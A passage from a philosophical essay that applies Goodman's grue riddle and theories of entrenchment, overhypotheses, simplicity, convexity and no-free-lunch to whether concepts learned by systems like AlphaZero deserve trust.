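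One could instead give each predictor its own record. Dorst rejects this option for people because past uses don't determine which class a single person has been using either. This objection is a little weaker for AlphaZero, because anyone can inspect its calculation. But C would then be projectible only for AlphaZero, which doesn't help a person deciding whether to rely on C.

The biggest mismatch between training and a projection history is that training is impressive because it corrects errors, while Goodman gives success almost no role. In a passage that Dorst quotes, he holds that the well entrenched predicates "have thereby become the right ones". Success matters only because a hypothesis with a known counterexample is no longer a candidate, so repeating it adds nothing to the predicate's record. The predicate keeps its existing entrenchment and can be used in the next hypothesis. A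 forecaster who has made a thousand different predictions with a favorite predicate, all of them wrong, has entrenched it just as well as one whose predictions all came true.

So people who trust C because training corrected it millions of times have a reason, the reliability of the process that produced it, but this is different from Goodman's reason. They would stop trusting C if that process turned out to be unreliable, however many predictions people had made with C.

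### New words for machine concepts

The other way for C to get a record is for people to learn it, name it and start generalizing with it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose something close to this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that because people and machines sort the world differently, people need new words for machthe machines' concepts and for human concepts they want to teach to machines. They accept that a long description in ordinary language might capture any machine concept. But nobody could think or talk efficiently if they had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and a word can combine with other words, as in "houseboat".

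Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also think new words protect researchers from seeing human ideas where there are none. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They would give the unit's concept its own label, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Goodman's theory gives another reason for a new label. Two predicates share a record of past projections only if they are true of the same things, so calling the unit's concept "sentiment" credits it with a record that belongs to a different class, while a new word would correctly start with no record.

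Their method works on a language model, which represents each word as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. They add a new word and adjust only its embedding, leaving the rest of the model frozen. They train the embedding on prompts that contain the word, each paired with a preferred and a rejected answer, so the word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. In two of their three experiments, the concept came from people. In one of these, they taught Google's model Gemma a word for variety. When prompted to guess a number from 1 to 9 without the new word, Gemma picks 5 or 7 nearly every time. With the word in the prompt, its guesses are more spread out.

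Only the third experiment took a concept from machine to people. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and graded them, and the researchers trained a new word to capture the difference between its highest-graded and lowest-graded answers. They then used the word to ask for fifty answers that were "extremely good" and fifty that were "extremely not good". Gemma gave the first group an average grade of 3.8 out of 5 and the second 3.2. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, it refused and mentioned hazardous ingredients. People can learn from this that Gemma marks refusals down and seems to favor effusive prose, but they could already say so in ordinary English.

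In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On new questions, the words closed an average of 92 percent of the gap between Gemma's normal behavior and the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what the words meant, although it had never seen definitions of them. To test a definition, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured how much of the gap it closed. Gemma's long definitions closed 83 percent on average, but for a word that made it overuse "like", the definition closed 32 percent and the word itself 103 percent. The first one-word synonym that Gemma offered closed only 25 percent on average.

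Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4, even though it had not learned the new word. The researchers call such a word a *machine-only synonym* because it works for machines but makes no sense to people.

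The word "lack" shows what can go wrong when people and machines share a vocabulary. It has a long record of use in English, and people and models could use it with each other for years without noticing that the models also take it to mean "brief". Human projections of "lack" would then be no evidence about the class of things the models pick out with it. This is a real case of what Dorst argues, that agreement in past use doesn't guarantee a common meaning. The argument can seem contrived when the example is "green".

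Most of these experiments used concepts that people already had, which made the results easy to check. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable, which is nearer to a concept without a human past. They could combine this word with words for short answers and for answers with numbers, while examples in the prompt generally failed to convey the concept to the model. These results show that a model can use the word, but such a concept becomes entrenched among people only if they can use it too.

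### Checking that people have learned the concept

People who set out to use C may end up using a neighboring concept, and their projections would then count toward the wrong class. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest a way to check. They want language models to teach their concepts to people in conversation, adapting to what each learner already knows. They define a machine concept as any property whose value is given by some function of the machine, from "the model refuses to answer" to "neuron 1383 fires". To test a learner, they propose having the learner predict the value for new cases and comparing the predictions with the machine's own values.

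The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts did not take this kind of test, because the study scored them only on whether they found AlphaZero's move. Kim and colleagues treat such results, like a rise in a player's rating, as a fallback for when nobody can query the concept directly. AlphaZero's concept vectors can produce a score for any position, so a direct test looks feasible, though somebody would have to decide how high a position must score to count as an instance of the concept.

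A player who sorted 95 of 100 new positions correctly would probably have a concept that overlaps heavily with C on positions like those in the test. The five misses would show that the concept isn't quite C, and nobody would know how the player would sort unfamiliar kinds of position. The test also scores answers against the machine's value, so a player could get a perfect score on a concept that has nothing to do with who wins. It therefore measures how well people have understood C and gives no evidence that C is fit for generalization.

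People may never adopt some concepts. In the paper that proposed new words, Hewitt and colleagues say that a successful word must refer to something just outside people's present understanding but still within reach. A concept further out can't gain a projection history through adoption, however good it is. The machine may also be a poor teacher. Kim and colleagues admit that models don't know why they behave as they do, and hope that the learner's questions will help both learner and model find out.

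### Warrant or habit

If chess players name C, learn it accurately and use it for twenty years, while C* remains a philosopher's example, then C becomes well entrenched and overrides C*. Goodman would see no further question to ask. Dorst quotes his phrase for the origin of entrenched predicates, "chance choices sanctified by habit".

This is unsatisfying in the case of C. If one chess school had learned C, and an older school with more pupils had learned a rival concept that agrees with C on every position known so far, the rival would be better entrenched. Goodman's theory would then favor the rival's prediction for the next position, even though the number of pupils in a school has no bearing on whether White is winning.

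A defender might reply that entrenchment has a good record, since people have mostly done well with their well entrenched predicates. Dorst answers this in a footnote, given here with the date moved to 2040. Call a hypothesis "protoprojectible" if it is projectible and the date is before 2040, or if it is unprojectible and the date is 2040 or later. Every past success of the rule "entrenched hypotheses are projectible" is also a success of "entrenched hypotheses are protoprojectible", but the two rules differ on which hypotheses to project from 2040 on. Preferring the first rule because "projectible" is the better entrenched word would assume what is in dispute.

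The first players to rely on C do so without any support from Goodman's theory, because a newly named C is nonprojectible whenever somebody raises C* against it. C's whole later record grows out of their choice. Goodman was content to attribute such first choices to chance, and he thought that a psychological explanation of what determined them would leave his theory unchanged. Chance is a poor description in the case of a machine concept, because the network's design, the training procedure and the rules of chess together led AlphaZero to C. Anyone who wants a reason to prefer C before it has a record will have to look for it in those three factors.

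Twenty years of use could still give people good grounds for trusting C, because players drop ideas that let them down. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim similarly argue that new words survive only if people find them useful. But the support would then come from C not having failed when it had many chances to, and researchers could collect the same evidence by testing C on new positions without ever naming it. People also keep words for reasons unrelated to prediction. Two of the paper's examples of successful new words are "doomscroll" and "vibe", and people don't keep using "vibe" because it leads to accurate forecasts. Chess is unusually strict about bad concepts, since players who rely on them lose games.

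## Can a new concept inherit standing from the family it belongs to?

In Goodman's theory, a predicate *earns* entrenchment when people project it, but it can also *inherit* entrenchment from a parent predicate. For example, nobody has generalized about a newly isolated metal, but chemists who melt one pure sample can reasonably expect the next to melt at the same temperature, because pure samples of each metal they already knew melted at a single temperature. Inheritance matters only when rival predicates have earned about the same amount of entrenchment, as C and C* have, since neither has earned any.

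A parent predicate describes a class rather than its members. "Species" is a parent of "lion" because lions as a class are a species, though no single lion is. Biologists have generalized about species for centuries, so the name of a newly discovered beetle species inherits some standing from "species".

### Bags from one stack

Goodman's own example is a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. One marble is normally poor evidence about a whole bag, but here most people would bet that the rest are black too. Two hypotheses are involved:

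- H: All the marbles in this bag are black.
- O: Every bagful from this stack is uniform in color.

The hypothesis O, "every bagful from this stack is uniform in color", is an *overhypothesis* of H, "all the marbles in this bag are black", because each predicate in O is a parent of the matching predicate in H. "Bagful from this stack" applies to the class of marbles in this bag, and "uniform in color" applies to the class of black marbles. An overhypothesis is *positive* if it has supporting cases, and O is positive because every bag that someone has emptied supports it. If O is itself projectible, it makes H more projectible than a single marble could. O is equally an overhypothesis of "all the marbles in this bag are white", so it doesn't favor black over white. It implies that the marbles in the bag share one color, and the marble drawn from the bag shows which color that is.

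### How much one marble can tell

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) turned this example into a calculation in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*. They use "overhypothesis" more loosely than Goodman, for any abstract knowledge that determines which more specific hypotheses a learner considers. Their model is *Bayesian*, meaning it starts with probabilities for various hypotheses and revises them as evidence comes in. It is also *hierarchical*, meaning it does this for single bags and the whole stack at the same time.

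Each bag has some share of black marbles between 0 and 1. The model treats these shares as random draws from a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves over that range, with parameters ab and a(1 − b). Here b is the average share of black marbles across the stack, and a controls how mixed each bag is. When a is small, nearly every bag is close to all black or all white. When a is large, every bag has roughly the same mixture. If k of the first n marbles from a bag were black, the chance that the next one is black is

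(ab + k) / (a + n)

It is as if the person had already seen a marbles from this bag, ab of them black, before drawing any. With b = 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Value of a | Earlier bags | Chance of a second black marble after one | Black marbles in a row needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | uniform | 95% | 1 |
| 1 | none seen yet | 75% | 9 |
| 10 | mixed | 55% | 90 |

The learner doesn't need to know a in advance, because draws from the bags provide evidence about it. Two marbles drawn from the same bag match 95 percent of the time if a is 0.1 and 55 percent of the time if a is 10. Each matching pair favors the smaller value by a factor of 1.75, so ten matching pairs from different bags favor it by about 270 to 1. A mismatched pair favors the larger value by 10 to 1. The full model compares all values of a and b in this way, starting from a weak expectation that bags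 are fairly uniform.

Drawing one marble from each bag gives no evidence about how uniform bags tend to be, because the chance that the first marble is black equals the average proportion of black marbles across bags, however uniform the bags are. Drawing a great many marbles from two bags reveals a lot about those bags but little about bags in general. Kemp and colleagues found that when bags are uniform and 64 marbles can be drawn, the best way to learn that bags are uniform is to draw two from each of 32 bags.

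People seem to reason in roughly this way. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Richard Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that nearly everyone in the tribe was brown-skinned but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. Kemp and colleagues gave their model twenty invented tribes in which skin color never varied within a tribe but obesity did. After seeing one brown-skinned member of a new tribe, the model expected 99 percent of the tribe to be brown-skinned, but it had to see many obese members before it expected most of the tribe to be obese. A version that could not learn a and b expected 75 percent for both traits after one example. Because the invented tribes stand in for the human variation participants had seen, the match shows only that such learning could explain their answers.

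### Zups

The model also helps explain how children learn words. Two-year-olds tend to extend a new noun to things of the same shape more readily than to things of the same color or texture. This *shape bias* is an overhypothesis about nouns. The psychologist Linda Smith and colleagues taught it early, to 17-month-olds. Over eight weeks, the children learned four made-up nouns, such as "zup". Each noun came with two objects that had the same shape but differed in size, texture and color.

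The experimenters then showed each child an object and asked for another of the same kind, offering one that matched in shape, one in texture and one in color. For the nouns they had learned, the children chose the shape match 88 percent of the time, and 66 percent in a repeat of the experiment. For an object from a category they had never seen, the figures were 70 and 65 percent, although children don't normally pass this test even at 19 months. The trained children also learned more names for objects in everyday life.

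Kemp and colleagues gave their model the same eight objects. Like the children, it preferred the shape match in both tests, slightly more strongly for the familiar categories. This is good evidence that the eight objects contain enough information to teach the bias, though the researchers make no claim about how children's minds do the calculation.

Smith's group trained other children on the same objects without naming them, using phrases like "here is one, here is another". These children could match the training objects by shape but did not extend the lesson to new categories. The model, however, predicts that they should have learned just as well as children who heard the names, provided they understood which objects belonged together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that they may not have. If so, the four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts were in a similar position, because nobody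 told them which puzzles shared a concept. Players who knew the grouping might have learned more from the same puzzles.

### Concepts as bags

Researchers could apply the model to machine concepts by treating each concept as a bag and all the concepts from one network as the stack. Each position that has the concept would be a marble, and its color would show whether the position favors White. Suppose they took fifty of AlphaZero's concepts and, for each one, checked whether two positions that have it favor White. If the two results nearly always matched, a would be small, and a few C positions would justify a firm prediction about the next one. If the results often differed, researchers would need to analyze many C positions before making such a prediction.

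The model's kind of inheritance is better than Goodman's entrenchment in one respect, because it depends on how the bags turned out rather than on how often people have generalized about them. A family of concepts that kept failing would give a new member no standing, however popular the family was.

So far, coming from AlphaZero's network is only weak evidence that a concept is projectible. Nearly all the candidates in the study by Schut and colleagues failed the teachability test. Some may have been sound ideas that were hard to teach, but many probably applied only to the position they came from. The concepts that passed form a smaller and more promising family.

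Another way to place C in a family is to measure its links to concepts people already have, and Schut and colleagues drew a graph of such links for AlphaZero. The measured links depend on which positions the researchers use. Suppose C agrees with "White's king is exposed" on 80 percent of the ten thousand examined positions. C* does too, because C and C* are identical on those positions. But researchers can also run the network on fresh positions without knowing who is winning in them. If C still agrees with "exposed king" on 80 percent of those, C* agrees on only 20 percent. Familiar chess concepts usually keep about the same overlap with one another from one large sample to the next, so only C behaves like a member of the family.

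Inheriting standing from "exposed king" gives some reason to prefer C, but it helps least where the two concepts disagree. That is where C would be most useful, since players could otherwise use "exposed king". In those cases "exposed king" is better entrenched and overrides C, so standing inherited from it can't justify trusting C over it.

### Symmetry as a parent

A network's design can also act as an overhypothesis. A protein has the same shape whichever way it faces, so biologists have no use for a predicate such as "folds tightly if it faces north and loosely otherwise". The part of AlphaFold2 that builds the three-dimensional structure respects this by construction, so rotating the coordinate system rotates the predicted structure and changes nothing else. Any concept of shape formed there has the parent predicate "does not depend on orientation". Physicists have successfully projected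 that predicate for centuries, so the new concept inherits some standing from it, even if no biologist can say what the concept is.

AlphaFold 3, its 2024 successor, dropped this constraint from the network that places the atoms. It was trained on randomly rotated copies of each structure so that it could learn the symmetry from examples. The learner with the marbles is in the same position, since each rotated copy is like another marble from the same bag. *The acquisition of inductive constraints* (Kemp, 2007) describes people as relying on some constraints that are innate and others that are almost certainly learned.

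A constraint built into a network can be wrong, and then every concept in the network inherits the mistake. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, so a network that could not tell a protein from its mirror image would miss something important. AlphaZero's network applies the same weights at every square, which treats a local pattern as meaning the same thing everywhere on the board. This suits Go better than chess, where a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting row. AlphaZero evidently learned to work around the mismatch, so this kind of design is more like a strong initial bias than a fixed rule.

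Learned constraints are hard to find. Kemp and colleagues mention an earlier neural network that learned a shape bias for solid objects and a material bias for non-solid ones. They point out that it is difficult to inspect such a network and decide which overhypotheses account for its success. Researchers know which symmetries AlphaZero's designers built in, but they would have to infer the learned ones from how the system handles new positions.

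Even a correct symmetry rules out only some rivals. Someone could list every protein examined so far, in all its orientations, then define a predicate that agrees with the network's concept on the list and reverses it for all other proteins. This rival doesn't depend on orientation either and has the same parent as the original, so symmetry gives no reason to choose between them.

### The wrong parents

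Every class has countless parents, and most of them are useless. For example, we could invent a word for anything that is either a bagful from the stack or a city's fleet of taxis. If every taxi fleet examined so far is uniform in color, this supports "everything the word applies to is uniform in color", which is an overhypothesis of H, but we shouldn't draw conclusions about marbles from taxis. Goodman answers that parents need entrenchment too. People often generalize about bagfuls and about fleets, but not about the two lumped together.

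The answer also covers grue-like parents. Say that a marble is *blite* if it is examined before 2040 and black, or not examined before then and white, and that it is *whack* if it is examined before 2040 and white, or not examined before then and black. Every uniform bag that people have emptied was all blite or all whack, so "every bagful is uniform in blite and whack" has as many supporting cases as O, which says that every bagful is uniform in color. After one black marble, O predicts that a marble still in the bag in 2040 will be black, and the rival predicts white. The counts are the same in both vocabularies, so the hierarchical model can't distinguish the two hypotheses. Kemp and colleagues built in color, shape and texture as its dimensions, and assumed that it could classify a new shape as a kind of shape. Goodman would choose O because "uniform in color" has a record of past projections.

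For AlphaZero, the comparable parent might be "pattern of pieces". Chess players have generalized about patterns of pieces for centuries, and C looks like one, while C* looks like a pattern with ten thousand exceptions. But C* is also a class of boards, so someone has to judge that it does not count as a pattern. In Goodman's theory, that judgment depends on what people have called patterns, so the machine's new concept still gets its standing from an old human word, the one that names its parent.

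A concept may also belong to several well-established families that support different expectations. We should expect little of C as a candidate vector from AlphaZero's network, since most candidates failed, but a lot of it as an idea from a much stronger player. A reasonable approach is to use the narrowest family with enough members to show a pattern, which here would be the concepts that passed the filters.

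Kemp and colleagues extended their model to find the families itself, by sorting categories into kinds and learning a separate a and b for each kind. They trained it on two categories of solid objects, each uniform in shape, and two categories of non-solid substances, each uniform in material. Without being told how many kinds there were or which categories belonged to each, it grouped the objects together and the substances together. It then matched a new solid thing by shape and a new non-solid one by material. This partly answers the worry about too many parents, because the evidence determined the grouping, though the researchers still chose solidity as one of the features to record and gave the model a preference for fewer kinds.

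### Standing for the parents

If C inherits its standing from a parent, the parent's standing needs a source too. Goodman's explanation ends with the fact that people have projected some parents and not others. Anyone who found that unsatisfying for "green" will also find it unsatisfying for "uniform in color".

The top level of the hierarchical model is a prior, the probabilities assigned to a and b before any data. Kemp and colleagues would add levels until the top one is so simple that nobody would object to it. They report that their main results changed little when they varied the prior on a, which suggests that the top level doesn't need to contain much. A learner can also become sure of the upper level before the lower ones. In one simulation, the model was given two marbles from each of 32 bags, and 22 of the pairs were mixed. It assigned a fairly high probability to bags in this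 stack being mixed, while its estimates for particular bags remained uncertain. Similarly, people could learn that a network's concepts are generally reliable before they understood any one of them.

The regress becomes less troubling but remains. Kemp and colleagues write that they "do not claim that overhypotheses can be generated out of thin air". Their prior assumes little about a and b, but choosing to count black rather than blite things also relies on a lot of prior knowledge.

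### Concepts without a family

The strangest concepts can inherit the least standing from their families. Suppose someone who has seen only all-black and all-white bags of marbles draws a green marble from a new bag. If they have learned that each bag is uniform in color, they will expect the rest to be green. If they have learned only that each bag is all black or all white, they will have no idea what to expect. An overhypothesis can therefore support predictions about a value nobody has seen before, but only along a dimension the learner already has, such as color or shape. A machine concept may be a new dimension, in which case nothing learned about the old ones applies directly.

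The search for new machine concepts makes it harder for a concept to inherit standing. The novelty filter that Schut and colleagues used selects concepts with weak links to what people already know. Such a concept can still belong to the family of AlphaZero's other concepts, but that family has almost no track record yet.

The extended model allows for a category unlike any before it. After two kinds with two categories each, and before looking at the next category's features, it assigns an 11 percent chance that the category is of a new kind. For a category of a new kind, it falls back on its starting assumptions about a and b, which are close to the middle row of the earlier table. There, a concept needs nine successes in a row to reach 95 percent, compared with one for a member of a uniform family and ninety for a member of a family known to be mixed. But C* would also reach 95 percent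 on the same nine positions, so we still need a reason to count in terms of C rather than C*.

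## Does simplicity favor the right concepts whatever the language?

Whether C is simpler than C* depends on the language we start from. If we start from C, defining C* takes C plus a list of the ten thousand examined positions, which is an obvious reason to count successes in terms of C. But as with green and grue, a speaker who started from C* would find C more complicated. Information theory seems to avoid this problem, because it measures simplicity in bits, and changing the language changes the count only by a limited amount.

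### Counting bits

The *description length* of a hypothesis is the number of bits (zeros and ones) it takes to state it in a fixed language. The two-part *minimum description length* rule also counts the bits it takes to state the data for someone who already knows the hypothesis. It chooses the hypothesis H that makes the total smallest for the data D:

L(H) + L(D given H)

Suppose a rough rule about which positions favor White takes 50 bits to state and gets 10 positions out of 1,000 wrong. Naming one position among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so listing the exceptions adds about 100 bits, for a total of 150. If a rule with no exceptions takes 400 bits, simplicity favors the rough one.

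The totals depend on the language. A *universal* programming language is one in which a programmer can write an interpreter for any other. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program in such a language that prints it. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, contrasts a million zeros and the first million binary digits of π, which both have short programs, with a record of a thousand coin tosses, which is a far shorter string but probably can't be described more briefly than by writing it out. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so in practice people use the length that compression software achieves.

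The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

To see why, take the shortest V program for x and put an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of it. The result is a U program that prints x and is longer than the original by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x. The same argument works with U and V swapped.

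The American researcher Ray Solomonoff turned this measure into a starting probability for every possible string of data. Imagine feeding a universal computer a program written by tossing a fair coin for each bit. *Solomonoff's prior* is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Each program's length is counted only up to the bit at which it has finished printing x. Every extra bit halves a program's contribution to M, so short programs dominate the sum. To predict the next bit, a learner compares M for the data followed by a 1 with M for the data followed by a 0. Changing the universal language changes M by at most a constant factor.

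### What grue costs

Stating that all emeralds are grue in a language with "green" and "blue" requires a date. Picking one day out of ten thousand years takes about 22 bits. If "before that day, otherwise" takes another 8, the grue hypothesis is 30 bits longer than the green one. Under a prior that halves with every bit, the odds start at 2³⁰ to 1, or about a billion to one, in favor of green. In a language with "grue" and "bleen", the green hypothesis needs the date, so the odds start at about a billion to one in favor of grue.

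Emeralds observed before 2040 fit both hypotheses equally well, so no number of them changes the odds. Once the date has passed, the starting odds hardly matter. If both hypotheses allow one exception in a hundred, each newly found green emerald multiplies the odds in favor of green by 99, and five are enough to overcome starting odds of a billion to one against it.

The theorem does limit the total number of mistakes. A result Müller sets out implies that if a program of K bits prints the true sequence, then M gives every opening stretch of that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K). This probability is the product of the chances the learner gave to each bit that actually came next. Each mistake, meaning a chance of one half or less for the actual bit, at least halves the product, so there can be at most K mistakes. A language in which the program is 30 bits longer therefore raises the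 limit by 30 mistakes, however many predictions the learner makes.

This guarantee is useful to someone who will keep predicting forever and can tolerate a few mistakes. It doesn't help with a prediction about the next emerald, because it doesn't limit when the mistakes occur, and they may all still be to come after any number of successes.

For machine concepts the constant can also be very large. Specifying a chess position takes about 150 bits, so a list of ten thousand positions takes 1.5 million bits, unless there is a shorter way to describe the list. Switching from a language with C to one with C* could therefore raise the limit on mistakes by 1.5 million, which is 150 times the number of positions anyone has examined.

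An ordinary programming language has neither concept built in, and it favors C over C*. Suppose the network that computes C has 20 million weights of 16 bits each. A program for C then takes about 320 million bits, and the obvious program for C* contains all of that plus the list. Nobody designed programming languages to favor C over C*, so the preference is at least not rigged. But the same accounting counts far too heavily against C when the alternative is something other than C*. Recording which of the ten thousand positions favor White takes only ten thousand bits, so the two-part rule favors listing the answers over using the network. C comes out simple only if people treat the network as part of the language, or divide its length among the millions of positions and many concepts it also serves.

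Müller considers it impossible in principle to find the correct universal language, or to average over all of them in a way that settles the matter, and he links this problem to Goodman's riddle. A suitable choice of language can give the next bit nearly any probability. He requires people to keep the language they start with, so they can't change it whenever a prediction fails, but they may still have started with a bad one. In his own speculative theory about physics, he accepts only predictions that come out the same in every universal language. That standard allows no prediction about an emerald first seen in 2041.

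### Large problems and small ones

One reply from complexity theory is that vocabulary matters only in small problems. A grue speaker writing down a whole science can define "green" once and then use it freely. The 30-bit definition adds very little to a theory that takes a million bits. Theorists care mostly about how description length grows as problems get larger, and changes of vocabulary barely affect that growth.

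The argument shows that two languages will roughly agree on how complex a large theory is, but not that they will agree on which of two nearly identical theories is simpler. Any large theory has a grue-like twin that differs from it in length by 30 bits. In the grue speaker's language the twin is shorter, so a simplicity prior still favors it by a billion to one.

The argument has an exception, because languages can also differ in what they can express. A language that allows statements nested to any depth can be exponentially more compact than one that stops at two levels. Someone who had never heard of differential equations could use Newton's mechanics only as a huge table of results, which would look no more elegant than a table of Ptolemy's epicycles. Chess players may be in this position with AlphaZero's concepts. If C looks to them like a long list of special cases, that may be because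 their language lacks the means to express it simply, so C's apparent complexity is weak evidence against it.

Leslie Valiant's theory of learning gives a better reason to care about short descriptions, which is that there aren't many of them. Suppose a learner fixes a list of N possible rules in advance and the true rule is on the list. The learner then sees m cases drawn at random, where

m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ)

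With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule on the list that fits all m cases will be correct on at least a fraction 1 − ε of future cases. There are about a billion 30-bit rules, so the learner needs about 2,540 cases to be 99 percent confident that every rule that fits them will be at least 99 percent accurate. For 60-bit rules, it needs about 4,620. A longer list requires more data because more of its rules will fit by luck.

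The guarantee is just as strong for an equally short list written in the language of grue and bleen, as long as the learner settled on the list before seeing the cases. The guarantee also requires future cases to come from the same distribution as the past ones, so, like a held-out test, it does not cover the emeralds on which green and grue differ.

### What can be measured directly

Simplicity can favor green for a good reason only if something outside the language rules out the language of grue. Scorzato, in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025, since revised), proposes that measurement does this. He starts from the problem that anyone can bundle all the laws of a theory into one symbol, Ξ, defined so that the whole theory reads Ξ = 0. Every theory, even a conspiracy theory, then has one very short assumption, so no ordinary count of assumptions can show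 which theory is simpler.

He answers that nobody can measure Ξ directly. A single direct measurement gives a central value and a *convex* range of error, meaning that the range includes everything between any two of its values. A thermometer may read 20 degrees, give or take one, but not "either 19 to 21 or 29 to 31". Someone might examine an emerald almost exactly at the start of 2040, with a clock that may be a minute off. The stone's color is green, within a small range. In terms of grue and bleen, the stone is grue if its first viewing fell just before the date and bleen if it fell just after, so the range splits into two patches. The observer has measured color and time and combined the results.

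Scorzato then defines the complexity of a theory as the length of its shortest formulation, but he compares only formulations that are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. Ξ = 0 generally fails the second condition. The grue theory has to include the quantities from which people calculate grue, so it is longer.

A critic might imagine a "grue-meter" that measures grue directly. Scorzato replies that it would either report a wide range near 2040, making it less accurate than a color meter and a clock, or detect some new physical quantity. The new quantity couldn't replace ordinary color, because even in the grue theory some objects stay green after 2040. The theory would need both, so it would again be more complex.

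The asymmetry is real, but with a good clock hardly any emeralds fall within the window of uncertainty. Scorzato's more practical case is a collection of green emeralds examined long after 2040, with no record of when anyone first saw them. Observers can tell that the emeralds are green but not whether they are grue. This case covers many more emeralds, but it depends on which facts people have recorded, and he admits that it is reminiscent of entrenchment.

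He also sets a modest goal for a solution. He thinks that asking whether simpler theories are more likely to succeed in the future returns us to Hume's problem, which he doesn't expect anyone to solve. He wants his account to match the choices on which scientists broadly agree, and he invites critics to find a case where it doesn't. Such an account would tell us what scientists mean by a good theory, but it would give us no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

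Applied to chess, the account favors the ordinary programming language over one with C* built in, because players can directly observe which piece is on which square, and C* takes longer than C to state in those terms. The account supports C less against an old idea such as "White's king is exposed". If the two fit the existing results equally well, the account selects the human rule, which is far shorter, and rejects C. If C fits better, it is more accurate but also more complex, so the account rules out neither.

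### Convex regions

Scorzato took the idea of convexity from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who uses it more broadly. Gärdenfors represents concepts as regions in a *conceptual space*, whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, saturation and brightness. Researchers often build these spaces from people's similarity judgments, placing things people find alike close together. Gärdenfors proposes that natural properties are convex regions, and that these are the properties people project.

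"Green" is convex, since any shade between two greens is green. "Grue" is not convex in a space with a time dimension. The midpoint between a green stone first seen in 2030 and a blue one first seen in 2050 is a turquoise stone first seen in 2040, which is neither green nor blue. Gärdenfors treats convexity as necessary but not sufficient for a property to be natural. "Not black" may also be convex, but nobody would call it a natural property.

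Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, asks whether the convexity criterion justifies anyone's inferences or only describes them. Gärdenfors raised the worry that people could each pick a space in which their favorite properties are convex. If someone draws the space with a grue-bleen axis in place of the green-blue one, grue becomes convex and green splits into two separate regions. He answers that our spaces are not arbitrary, because evolution shaped them, and creatures whose sense of similarity badly misled them left few descendants.

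Scholz replies that a useful habit of mind can be inaccurate. It is safer for a hiker to mistake a boulder for a bear than a bear for a boulder, so evolution may have left people too ready to see living agents in lifeless things. The concept of a ghost presumably occupies a convex region of our conceptual space, but that doesn't make ghosts real. A defender could say that science corrects such errors, but then our trust in the concepts would rest on the success of science rather than on convexity, and Hume and Goodman could already appeal to that success. Scholz concludes that convex concepts would deserve trust only if they also matched the structure of the world, an idea that leads to natural kinds and their causes.

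Evolution did not shape a machine's internal space. The nearest equivalent is training, which favors whatever works on the training distribution. Suppose researchers nonetheless found that the positions with concept C fill a convex region in one of AlphaZero's layers. This would prove little if they had defined C as scoring above some threshold along a direction, because the points that do so all lie on one side of a flat boundary and therefore always form a convex region.

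A network that computed C* would pass the same test. If its last step compares a weighted sum with a threshold, the C* positions form a convex region in the layer just before it. A flat boundary is also easy to find in so many dimensions. The AlphaZero study measured a rank of 8,269 at layer 19, so there is some set of 8,269 positions that a flat boundary could divide in any way, even at random.

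Convexity would be more informative if researchers had fixed the boundary using a few hundred positions and it still held on many thousands of new ones, or if separately trained networks with different designs had formed the same region. Both results would show that the region isn't an accident of the fit. But if the networks trained on similar games, they could all be wrong in the same unfamiliar positions.

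### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* show precisely why a learner must prefer some concepts to others. Suppose a learner has to sort cases by three yes-or-no attributes. There are eight possible cases, and it has seen the answers for five. The answers for the other three can be filled in eight ways, all of which fit the data. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets all three right in one of these eight possibilities, two right in three of them, one right in another three, and none right in the last. On average it gets half right, no better than guessing. The same holds for any learner and any number of attributes, if the average gives equal weight to every possible concept.

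Machine learning researchers often present the no-free-lunch theorem as Hume's problem in modern form. David Wolpert, who proved the first version, has also made the connection. Lauc (2018) argues in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?* that it is really Goodman's problem. The proof pairs each concept with a rival that relates to it as C* does to C, so that whatever a learner gains on one it loses on the other. Lauc points out that the difficulty is that too much follows from the data, rather than nothing. He restates Goodman's riddle to match the theorem, as the claim that no inductive strategy predicts new cases better than guessing when averaged over all possible languages.

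Lauc seems right about the construction, but the theorem is easier to escape than Goodman's problem because it needs every rival concept, while Goodman needed only one. Its conclusion holds only if shuffling the cases of any concept in the set of possible concepts always gives a concept that is also in the set, and Lauc notes that only a tiny fraction of sets meet this condition. Giving every concept equal weight is also extreme. With ten yes-or-no attributes there are 1,024 cases and 2¹⁰²⁴ concepts, and fewer than one in 16 million of these concepts has a description shorter than 1,000 bits. Nearly all the rest are tables of answers with no pattern to learn, and these dominate the average.

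The theorem therefore doesn't show that all learners are equally good in the world we live in. A learner that does better than chance does so because its initial preferences suit its task. Solomonoff's prior is one such set of preferences, and a neural network's design provides another.

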